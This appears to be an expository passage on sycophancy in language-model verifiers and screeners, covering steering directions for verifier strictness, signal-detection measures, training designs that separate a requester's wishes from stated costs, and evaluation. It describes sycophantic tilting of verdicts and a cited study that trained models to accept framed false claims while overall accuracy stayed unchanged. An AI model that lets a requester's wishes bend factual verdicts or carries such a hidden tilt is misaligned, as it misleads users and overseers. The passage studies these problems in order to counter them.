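In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) adjusted how readily a model reports faults in mathematical solutions, which is closer to a screening threshold. They had the model judge each faulty solution 16 times and kept the solutions that it sometimes accepted and sometimes rejected for the right reason. They then computed the average difference between the model's internal states just before it accepted and just before it rejected, which gave a direction for "stricter". The same method with correct solutions gave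 a direction for "more lenient".

Adding the strict direction to every case made the model miss fewer faults but wrongly reject more sound solutions, and adding the lenient one did the reverse. At the most effective settings, the strict direction cut missed faults by 33.3% and the lenient one cut wrongful rejections by 56.5%. A change of threshold should produce this trade-off. A developer who had measured a tilt could use such a shift to offset it, but the shift would apply equally to prompts in which the requester expresses no wish.

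Zhou and colleagues also built a selective version. A small classifier uses the model's internal state to estimate whether a solution is correct, then makes the model stricter with doubtful solutions and more lenient with sound ones. In FARE-20B, a model trained to check work, the share of faults found on competition problems rose from 28.5% to 37.3%, while wrongful rejections fell from 23.8% to 19.0%. If we treat the share of faults found as a hit rate, d′ rises from 0.15 to 0.55, while c barely changes (from 0.64 to 0.60). Both values of d′ are probably too low, because a fault counted as found only if the model identified the exact faulty step.

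So the selective version improved discrimination, at least in this model, because the classifier used information that the verdict didn't reflect. Results on the same problems were mixed for Qwen3-8B, which found more faults (21.5% instead of 18.0%) but also wrongly rejected slightly more sound solutions. Neither version of the method takes into account why a threshold is where it is, so neither can separate a response to the manager's wish from a response to the consequences of a mistake.

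### Training on wishes and costs together

Developers' published standards say that models should consider the purpose of a request without letting the requester's wishes sway the answer. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, said that the facts in an answer to an objective question should not depend on how the user phrases it. It also said that models should pay attention to the user's intent. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, opposes sycophancy and says Claude should consider the deeper goals and unstated standards behind a request. The two documents differ mainly in emphasis. For the budget screen, they imply that a wish for cuts should not change whether a licence counts as unused, but that the reason for the cuts may help to settle what "can cut" means.

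Training a model to ignore every mention of purpose would satisfy only half of this. It would remove the response to "I'm really hoping for a long list", but perhaps also the fair response to "we'll check every line before we cut it". *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, describes sycophancy as a failure of the rule

f(g(x)) = f(x) for every x

where x is a prompt, f is the model's response, and g is a change that should make no difference. For a screen, g should add a wish and nothing else. A change in costs needs a different rule, because it should reverse some verdicts.

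The training examples could therefore vary the wish and the costs independently. Under a precise rule, the earlier example of a licence with a 0.4 probability of being unused would give six training prompts:

| Stated cost | Stated wish | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong flag is four times as bad as a miss | None | No |
| A wrong flag is four times as bad as a miss | Find what to cut | No |
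| A wrong flag is four times as bad as a miss | Find what to keep | No |
| A miss is four times as bad as a wrong flag | None | Yes |
| A miss is four times as bad as a wrong flag | Find what to cut | Yes |
| A miss is four times as bad as a wrong flag | Find what to keep | Yes |

The right verdict here always follows the cost, whatever the wish, so a model can't do well by considering only the licence. Other examples should change the definition or the base rate, and many should be clear cases in which neither the costs nor the wish matters. The wish should appear at different points in the prompt and in many wordings, because the protection carried over poorly to new positions and cues. When Gupta, Zhang and Jin trained one method with suggestions in four positions, the protection did extend to the end of the prompt, though in Llama it became weaker at the start.

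Training targets should come from known answers and stated costs, because the model's unaided verdicts may already be tilted. One precedent is a study by Qian Wang and colleagues (2026), cited by Gupta, Zhang and Jin, that rewarded models for correct answers when half of the suggestions were right and half wrong. The models still performed well when the suggestion was right.

When the screening rule is vague, training needs a different target, because the requester's goal helps define the category. The best response to "find what we can cut" might be to ask for a definition, or to state the model's own definition before starting.

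An evaluation would need two scores. The first is the change in c between a wish to cut and a wish to keep, with the rule and costs fixed, which should be zero. The second is the change in c when the costs change and the wish stays the same. Going from the first cost in the table to the second should lower c by ln(16)/d′, according to the formula for the lowest-cost threshold, or about 1.08 for a model with a d′ of 2.56. A model that ignores all talk of purpose would score 0 on both, which is correct for the first score but misses the 1.08 change expected on the second.

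Measuring overall accuracy could miss the tilt completely. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026) deliberately trained models to be less careful with false claims presented in a particular style, such as an appeal to authority. With the right settings, accuracy and confidence stayed almost the same while the models changed which false claims they accepted. Evaluators should therefore compare verdicts on the same licences before and after training, and use wishes, costs and positions that did not appear in the training examples.
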